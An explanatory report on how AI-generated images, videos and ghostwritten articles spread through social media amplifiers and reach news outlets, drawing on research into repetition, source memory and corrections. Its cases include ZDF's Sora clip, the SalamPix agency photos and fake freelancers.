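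A rumour that suits enough people can spread without an organised operation. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta traces how a false rumour about the election moved in only a few days from anonymous accounts, some of which advocated kicking down doors, to the account Rasmussen Poll and then to the President of the United States. Rasmussen Poll's post, "But it DID Happen", had about a million views.

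Some accounts imitate news services to attract people who are trying to follow events. During the fighting between the United States and Iran in June 2025, Tuquero, a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found accounts with names such as "Iran Updaes Commentary" [sic] and "Iran News Daily Commentary". They had no connection with the Iranian government or any credible source, but their posts, which included AI-generated images, drew hundreds of thousands or millions of views.

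### When a president posts it

Officials differ from other amplifiers because journalists often report their posts whether or not they are true. On Sunday 30 August 2026, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video of explosions on Truth Social with the words "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!! President DJT". Kharg Island is Iran's main oil export hub, and the United States and Iran had traded attacks hours earlier, for the first time since July. Stewart and Lawder wrote for Reuters that it was unclear whether the post was a threat or whether an attack was under way. Several hours later there was still no evidence of an attack. The White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond to questions.

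If an anonymous account had posted the same clip, a news agency would have discarded it once it knew the clip was synthetic. It could not discard Trump's post, because the president commands the forces that would carry out such an attack. The post was possible evidence of what he intended to do, even though the video was worthless as evidence of what had happened on Kharg. It was also a fact that the president had told the public this.

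A news report about the post also repeats its claim. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Trump posts video of 'Kharg Island being blown to smithereens'*, was literally accurate and put his words in quotation marks, and the newspaper identified the video as AI-generated in the article's second sentence. But someone who saw only the headline would have learned that a video of the island's destruction existed, but not that it was synthetic. Reuters put "AI-generated" in its opening sentence, which adds very little length and removes most of the problem.

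Trump posted the Kharg clip under his own name. In other cases, politicians have given a covert operation's claim a respectable source it would otherwise have lacked. JD Vance repeated the story about Zelensky's yachts, and Marjorie Taylor Greene shared it while she was a member of Congress, according to Meduza. When Vance campaigned for Orbán in 2026, he repeated the false claim that Ukraine, rather than Russia, was interfering in Hungary's election, and anyone could then cite the vice-president for it. Defense One attributes that claim to Matryoshka, a second Kremlin-backed operation that works with Storm-1516.

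### How many of the posts carry a warning

X's main safeguard against these amplifiers is Community Notes, a system in which users write short corrections and other users rate them. Bloomberg found that notes flagged fewer than 20 percent of nearly 200 identified Storm-1516 fakes, according to a published summary of *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), an episode of its daily podcast, Big Take. Elsewhere, the summary describes this figure as a share of posts. That is a different measure, because hundreds of accounts can post one story and a note on one post does not necessarily appear on the others. The figure is good evidence that most of the material Bloomberg found went unmarked, but it does not show how many of the people who saw a story also saw a warning.

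ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center found a similar proportion in an older investigation. They examined 2,000 posts by verified accounts that repeated debunked claims in the first month of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. About 80 percent had no note.

The system's rules explain much of this. A note appears publicly only if users who have disagreed about other notes in the past agree that it is helpful. This stops one political side from labelling everything the other side posts, but it also means that an accurate note may never appear. A study reported in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) found that over nine in ten notes go unpublished. Some of those notes will have deserved to, and the figure does not measure how many false posts go without a note.

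Notes fail for at least two reasons. One is that they get too little attention. Columbia Journalism Review found that well over three-quarters of the recent notes it analysed had not received a rating. Another is that raters disagree. DiResta found that users had written 60 notes on posts about the Los Angeles rumour, and most had plenty of ratings, but none reached the status needed for display. Of the 51 accurate notes, 50 had apparently stalled, nearly all because the raters could not reach a consensus. Eight others argued that the rumour was true. More volunteers might solve the first problem, but they would do little when two camps disagree about the facts.

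### Hearing it again

Someone who follows several of these accounts may see a story more than once in a day. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called the illusory truth effect, since the 1970s. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

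In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino gave students lists of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate how likely each was to be true on a seven-point scale. Twenty of the statements appeared on every list. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings for the statements that appeared only once stayed about the same. Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010) and found that repetition raised ratings by an average of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on whether they compared repeated statements with their own earlier ratings or with new statements. Psychologists usually call an effect of that size moderate.

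In the main experiment of *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand showed 949 people real and fabricated political headlines, laid out as Facebook posts with photographs. Participants then rated the accuracy of those headlines mixed with new ones. Seeing a false headline once before raised its accuracy rating, even when it went against the participant's politics. In another experiment, the effect was still present a week later. The effect was small, and most people still disbelieved the false headlines. The share of participants who on average judged them accurate roughly doubled but stayed below one in ten.

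The researchers found no effect for absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille later found a small effect in *Is Earth a perfect square?* (2022), after repeating such statements several times. A fabricator still does better with a story that some people would find plausible anyway, such as one about a politician's hidden yacht.

Repetition has diminishing returns. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The second encounter produced the largest rise in perceived truth, and each one after that added less. If the same holds online, the tenth repost a person sees adds much less to belief than the second, and an operation gains more from reaching new people twice than from showing the same people a claim many more times.

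The effect also fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr measured this in *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), and published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They recruited 608 people, analysed results from 567, and had them rate repeated and new statements at four intervals after first exposure. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately afterwards, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. A difference of 0.14 points is too small to change many minds. But stories like the Cartier one spread within a few days, so many people would see the second post soon after the first.

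These experiments mostly used unfamiliar trivia or headlines that participants read in isolation. People on X see a claim alongside arguments, insults and jokes about it, and they usually already have an opinion of the politician it accuses. The direction of the effect is well established, but the laboratory results don't measure how many people came to believe any of Storm-1516's stories.

### Forgetting the source and trusting the sharer

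People often remember a claim without remembering where it came from. Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen tracked the web use of 986 people in Britain for *News brand attribution in distributed environments* (2019) and then asked them about stories they had recently read. About 80 percent of readers who had gone directly to a news site named the outlet correctly, compared with 47 percent of those who had arrived from social media and 37 percent of those who had used a search engine. People who go directly to a site have usually chosen it, so part of the difference comes from the readers rather than the route.

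Distrusting a source may not protect readers for long. A reader who distrusts an unknown website on Monday may by Friday remember only the claim that Zelensky had bought a yacht. Psychologists call it the sleeper effect when a message from a doubtful source becomes more persuasive over time. It is less dependable than the illusory truth effect. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), a review that combined the available experiments, Kumkale and Albarracín found that it appeared mainly when both the message and the reason to doubt it made a strong initial impression, and that it was stronger when people learned the reason after seeing the message. Someone scrolling quickly past a post may not meet these conditions.

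On social media, people also see who shared an article, often more prominently than who published it. In *"Who Shared It?"* (2017), the Media Insight Project, a collaboration between the American Press Institute and the AP-NORC Center, tested whether the sharer or the publisher matters more. It showed 1,489 American adults a simulated Facebook post of a health article, apparently shared by a public figure they had earlier said they trusted or did not trust. The article was attributed to either the Associated Press or an invented website. Roughly half of those who saw it from a trusted figure thought the article had its facts right, compared with about a third of those who saw it from a distrusted one. Participants also had more confidence in the invented website's article when a trusted figure shared it than in the Associated Press article when a distrusted figure did.

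That result fits the Clemson researchers' account of why operators want influencers. But it comes from a single article, which was not false and covered an uncontroversial subject. People might look harder at the publisher's name when a story accuses a head of state.

Repetition and a credible source together seem to make a claim more believable than either does alone. Nadarevic and colleagues varied both in four experiments, reported in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020), and found that each raised truth ratings and that the two effects added up. Repeating a statement in the same words raised belief in it, while a version that contradicted the original lowered it.

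Far less research has tested any of this on synthetic images or video. Studies that added pictures used ordinary ones, and their results conflict. Smelter and Calvillo found in *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines* (2020) that a photograph made headlines more believable, but Nadarevic and colleagues found that pictures did not change how believable their statements were. Ahmed and colleagues asked about deepfakes directly in *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (2024), a survey in eight countries. People who said they had already come across particular deepfakes were more likely to believe them. A survey cannot show that the earlier exposure caused the belief, because people who believed a video may have remembered it better or may follow the kind of account that posts such videos.

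An operation can also succeed without convincing many people. Linvill and Warren tracked eleven Storm-1516 stories about Zelensky's supposed extravagance. Linvill explains in Jackson and Hendrix that in the week after each story appeared, an average of about 8 percent of all X posts about Zelensky concerned that story. They identified these posts largely by counting words such as "yacht" that had rarely appeared alongside his name before, so the figure includes posts that mocked or denied the story. Linvill thinks the aim is to change what people talk about more than what they think, partly because politicians may take the volume of discussion as a sign of what the public believes.

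## How newsrooms come to publish fabricated material

Paid accounts can make a story familiar on X, but a report by a trusted news organisation gives it a much more credible source. Most newsrooms have checks that should catch fabricated material, but in 2025 and 2026 some still got through, including video a reporter took from the internet, pictures a photo agency delivered, and articles an unknown writer sent in. The newsroom had usually checked something, such as the supplier's reputation or the quality of the prose, but not whether the item was genuine.

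### Video from the internet

On 15 February 2026, ZDF's flagship evening news programme, *heute journal*, aired a report that led the broadcaster to recall its New York correspondent, Nicola Albrecht. While the commentary said that American immigration officers "take children away from their parents", the report showed a clip of men in uniform separating a mother from her children. The clip carried the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. heise online's *ZDF* lists other signs that it was synthetic, including an invented official crest, a generic uniform, blurred details and an officer who showed his face. Another clip, of an officer leading a minor away, came from Florida in 2022 and was unrelated to immigration. The minor had threatened a school shooting, and the officers were local police.

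According to heise online's *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*, ZDF's lunchtime programme had already broadcast a slightly longer version of Albrecht's report on 13 February, with authentic pictures where the Sora clip later appeared. The broadcaster has said that Albrecht adapted the report for the evening and took two scenes from the internet, but it has not explained why the report needed changing or who asked for the change. The heise commentary goes too far in concluding that the earlier version largely rules out stupidity as an explanation, because someone may have wanted a more dramatic scene and failed to notice where it came from.

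Two safeguards should have stopped the clip. ZDF's internal rules allow AI-generated material only with a journalistic reason, a label and an explanation of the context, and the *heute journal* editors had to approve the report before it aired. The rules could help only if somebody recognised the clip as synthetic and acted on it. ZDF later admitted that the editors should have noticed the scene, but heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco* says it remains unclear who was responsible for approving the report. Editors may have less reason to question each shot in a senior colleague's finished report than in a stranger's footage. They did know about the general risk, since the presenter, Dunja Hayali, introduced the report by saying that many videos of immigration raids were circulating and "not all of them are real".

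ZDF's account of what went wrong changed during the week. On Monday it blamed a "technical error", saying a label identifying the AI images had not carried over when the report was transferred. A spokesperson told heise online that the report showed how both real and AI-generated images create a climate of fear, although the report never mentioned fakes. On Tuesday the news director, Anne Gellinek, apologised and said the report should not have gone out in that form. On Friday ZDF recalled Albrecht.

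These explanations describe different failures. A label lost in the transfer implies that someone at ZDF knew the clip was synthetic and meant to broadcast it anyway, while saying that the editors should have noticed implies that they didn't know. Both could be true if the correspondent's office knew the clip's origin and the programme's editors did not, but ZDF has not said so. The difference matters for prevention because better detection would not stop a journalist from knowingly choosing a synthetic clip.

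It was ZDF's second known lapse in two months. According to an AFP report in The Local, its fact-checkers found in January that an image ZDF had carried, supposedly of the former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro after his capture by American soldiers, was AI-generated.

After the February broadcast, Nathanael Liminski, a state media minister, told ZDF's supervisory council that pictures without authentic originals should stay out of the news, according to osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul*. Looking for the original would probably have exposed the Florida clip too, by tracing it to 2022. But applied strictly, the rule would also exclude a lot of genuine eyewitness video, because people who film a raid or an air strike often post it anonymously and cannot be reached.

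### Pictures from a trusted agency

A reporter who copies a clip from social media has reason to question whether it is authentic. Agency pictures come with a caption, a credit and a licence, and newsrooms pay for them partly to avoid having to question their authenticity.

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database because it suspected that some were AI fakes. They came from an Iranian agency called SalamPix. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) trace how SalamPix's pictures reached newsrooms in *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. SalamPix supplied pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which passed them to the databases of other agencies, including dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany. Those agencies supplied the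 news magazine *Der Spiegel*. The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws got three of the fakes through ANP and used them on its website and in its app.

According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, *Der Spiegel*'s investigation found that many other German outlets had also used SalamPix material. They included the left-wing *taz*, the conservative *Welt*, the tabloid *B.Z.* and several public broadcasters. Their politics made no visible difference, since they bought pictures from the same few suppliers.

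Paul Melcher, a former photo-agency executive, explains in Kaptur, a trade site about visual technology, how agencies verify news pictures. Each agency that handles a picture is supposed to check that it is unaltered and shows what the caption describes. ANP receives about 60,000 pictures a day from 129 partner agencies, far too many to check this way, so agencies vet a supplier once and then treat everything it sends as verified. SalamPix had passed this vetting. The photographer vouched for the picture, SalamPix for the photographer, Abaca for SalamPix and the German agencies for Abaca, and none of them needed to examine the picture closely.

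The volume of pictures is a good defence for agencies that pass on fabricated images, but a much weaker one for their customers. At ten seconds a picture, ANP would need about 21 people, each working eight hours without a break, to glance at one day's intake. Ten seconds might be enough to notice a melted hand, but not to check a caption. A publisher, however, has to check only the pictures it intends to use. Deutsche Welle has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day since the start of 2026, but it publishes only a small fraction of them. RTL had to remove three pictures.

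German law gives those customers some protection. Under a doctrine called *Agenturprivileg*, or agency privilege, a publisher that runs material from a recognised news agency without checking it independently is not liable if it turns out to be false. No statute contains this rule. According to Melcher, German courts developed it over about fifty years and the Federal Constitutional Court affirmed it, on the grounds that the press could not report promptly and comprehensively if it had to verify every item again. The protection has limits:

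- It ends as soon as the publisher has concrete reasons to doubt the material.
- Once the agency sends out a correction or a "kill notice", an instruction to withdraw an item, the publisher must act quickly.
- The publisher still owes ordinary journalistic care, and more of it when the item could seriously damage someone's reputation.

The doctrine covers liability and does not make an agency picture more reliable. It may also discourage publishers from checking pictures, because a publisher that examines one and finds something odd can no longer rely on the privilege, while one that never looks has no concrete reason for doubt. Courts could hold that a careless publisher has breached its duty of care, but it is hard to see who would sue over a street scene from Tehran that defames nobody.

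The agencies disclosed where the pictures came from. One credit line, "SalamPix / ABACAPRESS / picture alliance", named every company in the chain. As in the Cartier story, the trail was complete, but an editor could stop checking at the most familiar name, which belonged to a company reselling another agency's file.

### How the SalamPix pictures came to light

Belga, the Belgian news agency, told ANP that it had doubts about SalamPix. ANP examined the files' metadata and ran forensic checks. It found several signs of manipulation, blocked the supplier and warned RTL. *Der Spiegel* then had a German forensics company, Neuramancer, analyse five suspicious pictures. The company judged three of them likely to be AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran,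 contained traces of Flux 2, an AI image generator. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no signs of manipulation.

*Der Spiegel* had picked pictures that already looked wrong, so its figure of four out of five doesn't show how much of SalamPix's output was fake. ANP removed everything from the supplier, so the thousand photographs it removed can't be taken as a count of fakes either. Nobody has published how many of those photographs were genuine.

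Deutsche Welle's fact-checkers went through earlier SalamPix material and found a picture that supposedly showed protesters fighting security forces in Mahabad in November 2022. It had deformed fingers and misaligned windows, which were typical faults of image generators at that time. If SalamPix distributed it in 2022, the single check on incoming material had been letting fakes through for more than three years.

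The whole chain may not have been a propaganda operation. An Iranian photographer admitted taking pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the Iranian regime, and adding them to the agency's system without labelling them. That would explain a picture of an impressive aircraft carrier. It does not easily explain the Mahabad picture, or another AI-generated one that supposedly showed a gunman from the security forces firing on demonstrators in Tehran in January 2026, since the Guards had little reason to publicize either scene. Someone may have made those two just to sell to European editors. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, said that SalamPix had been sloppy, which fits the idea that the pictures came from several sources and nobody sorted them.

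The Guards had used an agency before. In 2008 they released a photograph of a missile test with a fourth missile added to hide a misfire. AFP distributed it, and it ran on front pages around the world before the *New York Times* exposed it, within a day. In 2026 the regime-aligned *Tehran Times* published its own fake, an AI-altered Google Earth image that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar installation in Qatar. Few foreign editors would have trusted that picture coming from the *Tehran Times*, but the SalamPix pictures reached them under the names of a French and a German agency.

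After the affair, some German magazines reportedly asked their agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake. Melcher objects that this frees publishers of responsibility, and argues that sharing it gives everyone in the chain a reason to check. The SalamPix case doesn't fit his argument well, because responsibility was already shared and each company still took the previous one's word. He argues more convincingly that a publisher with such a letter would have even less reason to check. He also estimates that the chain works for about 99.9 percent of pictures, but supporting that figure would require knowing how many fakes have gone undetected.

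### Articles from writers who do not exist

Opinion pages and features desks take work from people they have never met. They usually judge it by whether the idea is interesting, the text reads well and the author seems qualified. A language model can now produce all of this on request.

In February 2026 OpenAI described an operation it called No Bell. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI had investigated and banned a ChatGPT account that probably originated in Russia. The account's user wrote commentary about African politics, mostly praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The operation was named after an article proposing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. The user also sometimes pasted in detailed feedback in Russian, attributed to a manager.

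African news websites published many of these articles under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. His biography in the *Sunday Independent*, a South African newspaper, listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and he supposedly worked for an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI's investigators found his byline on 53 articles but no other credible evidence that he existed. They searched Norway's national research database and the Bergen university library and found no trace of him. A photograph published as his also appeared on the profile of a law student in Saint Petersburg.

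An editor could have made the same searches in a few minutes. At least one site seems not to have read the text closely either. The user had removed the dashes that people associate with ChatGPT's writing, which garbled a passage in one article, and a Ghanaian website published the passage without fixing it.

The articles did much better on news sites than on social media. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three others had almost none. The operation had gone straight to publishers without using amplifiers. Because the articles appeared on established news sites, OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of category four on the Breakout Scale, which covers operations that reach mainstream media. Three articles written by the operation or published under Godsin's name accused the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall of using a South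 African subsidiary to get around export controls, so anyone repeating the accusation could cite a newspaper and a doctor.

The same OpenAI report describes Trolling Stone, an operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. The people behind it worked from several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and those in Pakistan had links to a business that does such work for hire. The group translated articles defending Rudnev from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, posted them on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets, and had ChatGPT write comments from supposed readers. Regional news sites in Argentina also published some of the articles.

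One of these articles shows how such a placement can be used. *Rolling Stone Argentina* had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru" in June 2025. On 26 October, a Russian-speaking user edited a reply with ChatGPT, and it appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. The operation's commenters then complained about the magazine's journalism under its posts about music and cited the operation's own article as a refutation. Few people seem to have cared, since the operation's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

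OpenAI could not establish how the Argentinian sites came to receive and accept the articles. The operators may have fooled an editor, or they may have paid for the space, as somebody apparently did when *The Nation* ran the Cartier story among its sponsored content. If they paid, the articles bypassed the newsroom's checks.

### Margaux Blanchard

The best-documented fake freelancer seems to have wanted fees rather than influence. From April 2025, several British and American publications ran articles by someone calling herself Margaux Blanchard. Most contained case studies of named people whose details nobody could confirm, according to *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* in Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists. *Business Insider* published two of her personal essays within two days, and the free-expression organisation Index on Censorship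 printed her article about journalism in Guatemala in its magazine. Futurism's *Wired, Tired* reports that *Wired* ran a feature on 7 May that mentioned a 34-year-old ordained officiant in Chicago who does not seem to exist, and that Mashable then recommended the feature to its readers as a "charming feature".

Talking Biz News' *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* quotes *Wired*'s later account of what happened. The writer discussed the angle and the fee in the usual way, accepted suggestions and answered the editor's notes promptly and pleasantly. *Wired* admitted that the story had not been through a proper fact-check. Suspicion arose only after publication, when the writer could not provide the details the payments system required and insisted on being paid by PayPal or cheque.

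An editor then ran the text through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as probably human-written. The tools may have been wrong, as they often are, or a person may have written or heavily revised the text. Index on Censorship concluded only that its article "appears to have been written by AI". The evidence that Blanchard's sources were invented is considerably stronger than the evidence about how she wrote the text, and the invented sources are what matter to readers of *Wired*.

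Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, caught Blanchard with an ordinary search. She had offered him a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained in secret to examine deaths. He looked for more about Gravemont, found nothing, and soon realised that the town did not exist, according to The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*. Furedi alerted Press Gazette, whose reporters began to contact the other publications. One of them, Naked Politics, a British site for young people, withdrew an article on children's mental health services because it could not trace the experts Blanchard had quoted, Press Gazette reported.

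*Wired*'s payments system had accidentally worked as an identity check. The same thing happened in 2026 at the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, which published an AI-written column and became suspicious only after the author sent an invoice in a different name. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes both cases. A political operation that offered its articles free would probably escape this check, because it would never have to deal with the accounts department. OpenAI does not report whether anyone paid Dr Godsin.

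Editors also receive many more such pitches than before. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes a department head at a large British tabloid who described "a blizzard" of AI-written ones. Bad writing used to give fakes away. Paul Linford, who edits the regional-media site HoldtheFrontPage, recalled that its reporters had recognised a fake newspaper, *The Bournemouth Observer*, because it was so poorly written. He told Index on Censorship that he expected fakes to become harder to spot.

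### How often outlets publish AI material by mistake

Melcher cites a survey of 534 people as showing that 23.6 percent of media outlets had at some point unintentionally published AI-generated material, compared with 18.6 percent in the previous year's survey. The figures rest on a smaller and more mixed group than Melcher's summary suggests. They come from *Image Market* (Bauernschmitt 2026), the eighth in a series of surveys of the German picture trade by a working group at the Hochschule Hannover, a university of applied sciences.

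Bauernschmitt put this question only to the 232 participants who bought pictures for publications or companies, not to the 281 photographers or the 21 people who worked for picture agencies. Of the 225 buyers who answered, about 53 said yes. Only half of the buyers worked for journalistic media, and another 29 percent worked in advertising or public relations. Bauernschmitt does not break down the answers by employer, so the rate among newsrooms could be higher or lower than 23.6 percent. Several buyers could also have worked for the same outlet.

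The apparent increase is even weaker evidence. The question asked whether the respondent or the publication had *ever* published AI-generated pictures or video by mistake. Anyone who has done so once will always count, so the share should rise over time even if mistakes become no more common. With samples of this size, a difference of five percentage points would also occur by chance about one time in five. The trade associations that invited participants may also have reached those who worry most about AI.

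A mistake of this kind may not have misled anyone about the news. Bauernschmitt found that nearly half of the 894 million pictures on Adobe's stock site were AI-generated in March 2026. An editor who wants a picture of a laptop for a column can easily pick an AI-generated one without realising it. But respondents could report only the mistakes they had discovered. The survey closed on 28 February 2026, the day the war with Iran began and before ANP blocked SalamPix. Some buyers who had already published SalamPix's fakes would therefore have truthfully answered no.

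Melcher also uses the survey to argue that agencies are the cleanest part of the trade, because AI-generated pictures made up only 0.015 percent of their stock. Only twelve agencies gave a figure, and they could count only the pictures they knew to be synthetic. An agency that held SalamPix's fakes in January would have counted them as photographs. The survey's sponsor, dpa/picture alliance, was among the distributors of those fakes, although nothing suggests that it influenced the results.

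The safest reading is that nearly a quarter of a self-selected group of German picture buyers knew of at least one such mistake. There is no comparable figure for articles. Tobitt's list of mishaps is useful for examples, but it mixes fake authors with staff members' unauthorised use of AI and quotations invented by a chatbot. It also can't be used to calculate a rate, because it doesn't include the number of articles that caused no trouble.

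### What newsrooms check

Newsrooms have most often responded to these mistakes by writing rules. In Bauernschmitt's survey, the share of picture buyers whose publication had guidelines on AI tools rose from 38.6 to 55.7 percent in a year. The German news agency dpa generally prohibits AI-generated photographs and video in its news (dpa, 2026). Such rules only help when staff know that material is AI-generated. They would have prevented the ZDF broadcast if someone there knew what the clip was, but they could not keep out a SalamPix picture that everyone took for a photograph.

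Large broadcasters employ people to check material from outside. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, open-source specialists at the Dutch public broadcaster NOS filtered out dozens of images a day that were plainly fake or that they could not verify, according to Suriname Times' *AI-nepvideo's volop ingezet in oorlog tussen Israël en Iran*. They often had to admit that they could not tell whether an image was real, which is hard to do in a hurried newsroom. Such specialists can also stop only what colleagues send them. Colleagues send them video from social media because everyone distrusts it, but an agency picture or a colleague's finished report may be published without this check.

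Checkers often begin with visible faults. In the picture of a supposed missile strike on a Tehran street, Baig and Kietzmann found lettering that belonged to no language, bulging walls, and vehicles that matched no existing model. The gunman in the picture of the January protests wore two different shoes and had part of his hand missing. Such faults are good reasons to reject a picture, but one without them may still be fake, because each new generation of image models makes fewer of these mistakes. The faults in the Mahabad picture were typical of 2022.

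Forensic software finds traces that people cannot see, as it did with Flux 2, but people can also use its authority to discredit genuine pictures. Erfan Kouchari photographed the 1 March 2026 strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran for a state-affiliated Iranian news service. His pictures were real, but according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, people online attacked them with "heatmaps", coloured overlays that supposedly revealed AI manipulation. The photographs had reached the outside world through Abaca, the French agency that also distributed SalamPix. An editor who responded to the SalamPix scandal by rejecting everything Iranian from Abaca would have discarded evidence of a real attack.

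The checks that exposed Blanchard and Godsin relied on information outside the text. Furedi looked for a town, *Wired* needed bank details, and OpenAI's investigators searched a library catalogue. A language model can write a convincing paragraph about Gravemont, but an editor can still check whether the town exists. The nearest equivalent for pictures is to ask for the rest of the shoot. A photographer who was in the street usually has other frames from the same minutes and can describe where he or she stood. This takes a phone call and perhaps an hour, so a newsroom can reasonably do it for the few pictures that carry a story, but not for 60,000 a day.

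### Whether debunking a fake spreads it

A newsroom that catches a fake still has to decide whether to report on it. Whitney Phillips, a media scholar, argued in *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018) that even critical coverage can give manipulators an audience they would not have found themselves. She advised journalists to wait for a "tipping point", when a story has spread beyond the community where it began. Some operators seem to count on journalists not waiting. The people behind the Russian operation Matryoshka have emailed hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking them to verify the operation's own fakes. The Finnish company CheckFirst, which documented these emails in *Operation Overload* (2024), thinks the senders want to waste the checkers' time and get the fakes into their articles.

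Research on repetition makes it plausible that readers of a correction will remember the claim and forget that it was false. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (2020). They gave some participants corrections of false claims they had probably not seen before, and questioned them a week later. On the whole, these participants did not believe the claims more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. However, they had read short, clear corrections, while many people see only the headline of a debunking article.

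The other worry is that debunking a fake will bring it to more people, which those experiments did not measure. Someone who reads about a fake may look it up, share it as a joke, or argue about it with people who had never heard of it. The risk depends mostly on how widely the fake has already spread. The BBC found that the three most-viewed fake videos of the June 2025 war had more than 100 million views between them, so an article debunking them could hardly make them better known. But a single story on a national news site about the Fish Food post, which had 57 views, would multiply its audience thousands of times.

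Phillips's rule works well in both of those cases. It is harder to apply to cases in between, partly because operators can buy views to make a story appear to have reached the tipping point. It also does not cover a newsroom's own mistakes, which readers have already seen under its name. When Deutsche Welle explained how it had come to use SalamPix pictures, it reprinted several so that readers could learn what to look for. It placed warning marks over the picture at the top of the article, so that anyone who copied the picture would copy the warning too.

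## What corrections repair after publication

By the time a newsroom withdraws a fabricated picture or a platform deletes a video, people will have copied, summarised or described it. In 2025, videos repeating a false claim about Canadian prime minister Mark Carney drew millions of views, though they contained none of the deepfake the claim came from.

### The Carney video and its retellings

The deepfake gained attention on TikTok on 27 April 2025, the day before Canada's federal election. In it, Carney seemed to announce that the government would soon phase out older vehicles. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, published that June, traces it to an account called @smart.feed, whose owner had dubbed footage of Carney's speech about American tariffs with a clone of his voice. The post had TikTok's label for AI-generated content, the caption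 named the voice-cloning tool, and the tool's watermark was on the video. Some of the account's other videos were clearly parodies, so its owner may not have meant to deceive anyone. But this one looked like an official announcement, and it exaggerated a real policy, under which all new cars in Canada are to be zero-emission by 2035.

| Version, all in 2025 | What warned the viewer | Views |
|---|---|---|
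| Original on TikTok, 27 April | AI label, caption and watermark, until its removal | Over 2 million by DFRLab's count, over 3 million in one day by Radio-Canada's |
| @DisrespectedThe on X, 4 May | A Community Note and a "manipulated media" label | About 2.4 million |
| @LangmanVince on X, 4 May | No "manipulated media" label | About 1.5 million |
| Grace Unfiltered on TikTok, 5 May | No warning that DFRLab mentions | Almost 4 million |
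| Real White Rabbit on TikTok | No warning that DFRLab mentions | About 2.7 million |

In the last two videos, two popular influencers who did not specialise in Canadian news told their followers about the supposed rule without showing the footage. Together, these videos had about 6.6 million views, roughly as many as the original and the two large X posts combined. Some people will have seen more than one version. DFRLab does not say when the original was removed, so it is unclear how many of the 6.6 million views came after that. But comments on Grace Unfiltered's video suggest that at least some viewers believed him.

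Labels, watermarks and deletion apply to files, but these files, like the Cartier video, were genuine recordings of people talking. Only checking the claim itself could have helped, and someone would first have had to notice that a commentator on American news was repeating a Canadian deepfake. AFP had debunked the video, but fact-checks tend to reach fewer people than the viral item, as Brittani Kollar of the media literacy project MediaWise says in DW's *Are ICE fakes trying to drown out real videos?* (2026).

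### Why warnings only partly work

Even people who accept a correction often keep using the false information when they think about what happened. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in their understanding of the event. If the only evidence against a suspected driver turns out to be a fabricated video, people still want to know who was driving, and the fabricated answer is the only one they have.

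Retractions also seem harder to process than other information. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions*, adapted a standard laboratory experiment and found that participants changed their beliefs less after a retraction than after equivalent new information. Participants also responded to retractions more slowly and less accurately.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings on deepfakes in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched an invented official, John Carter, admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some had first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely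 guilty), with zero meaning impossible to say.

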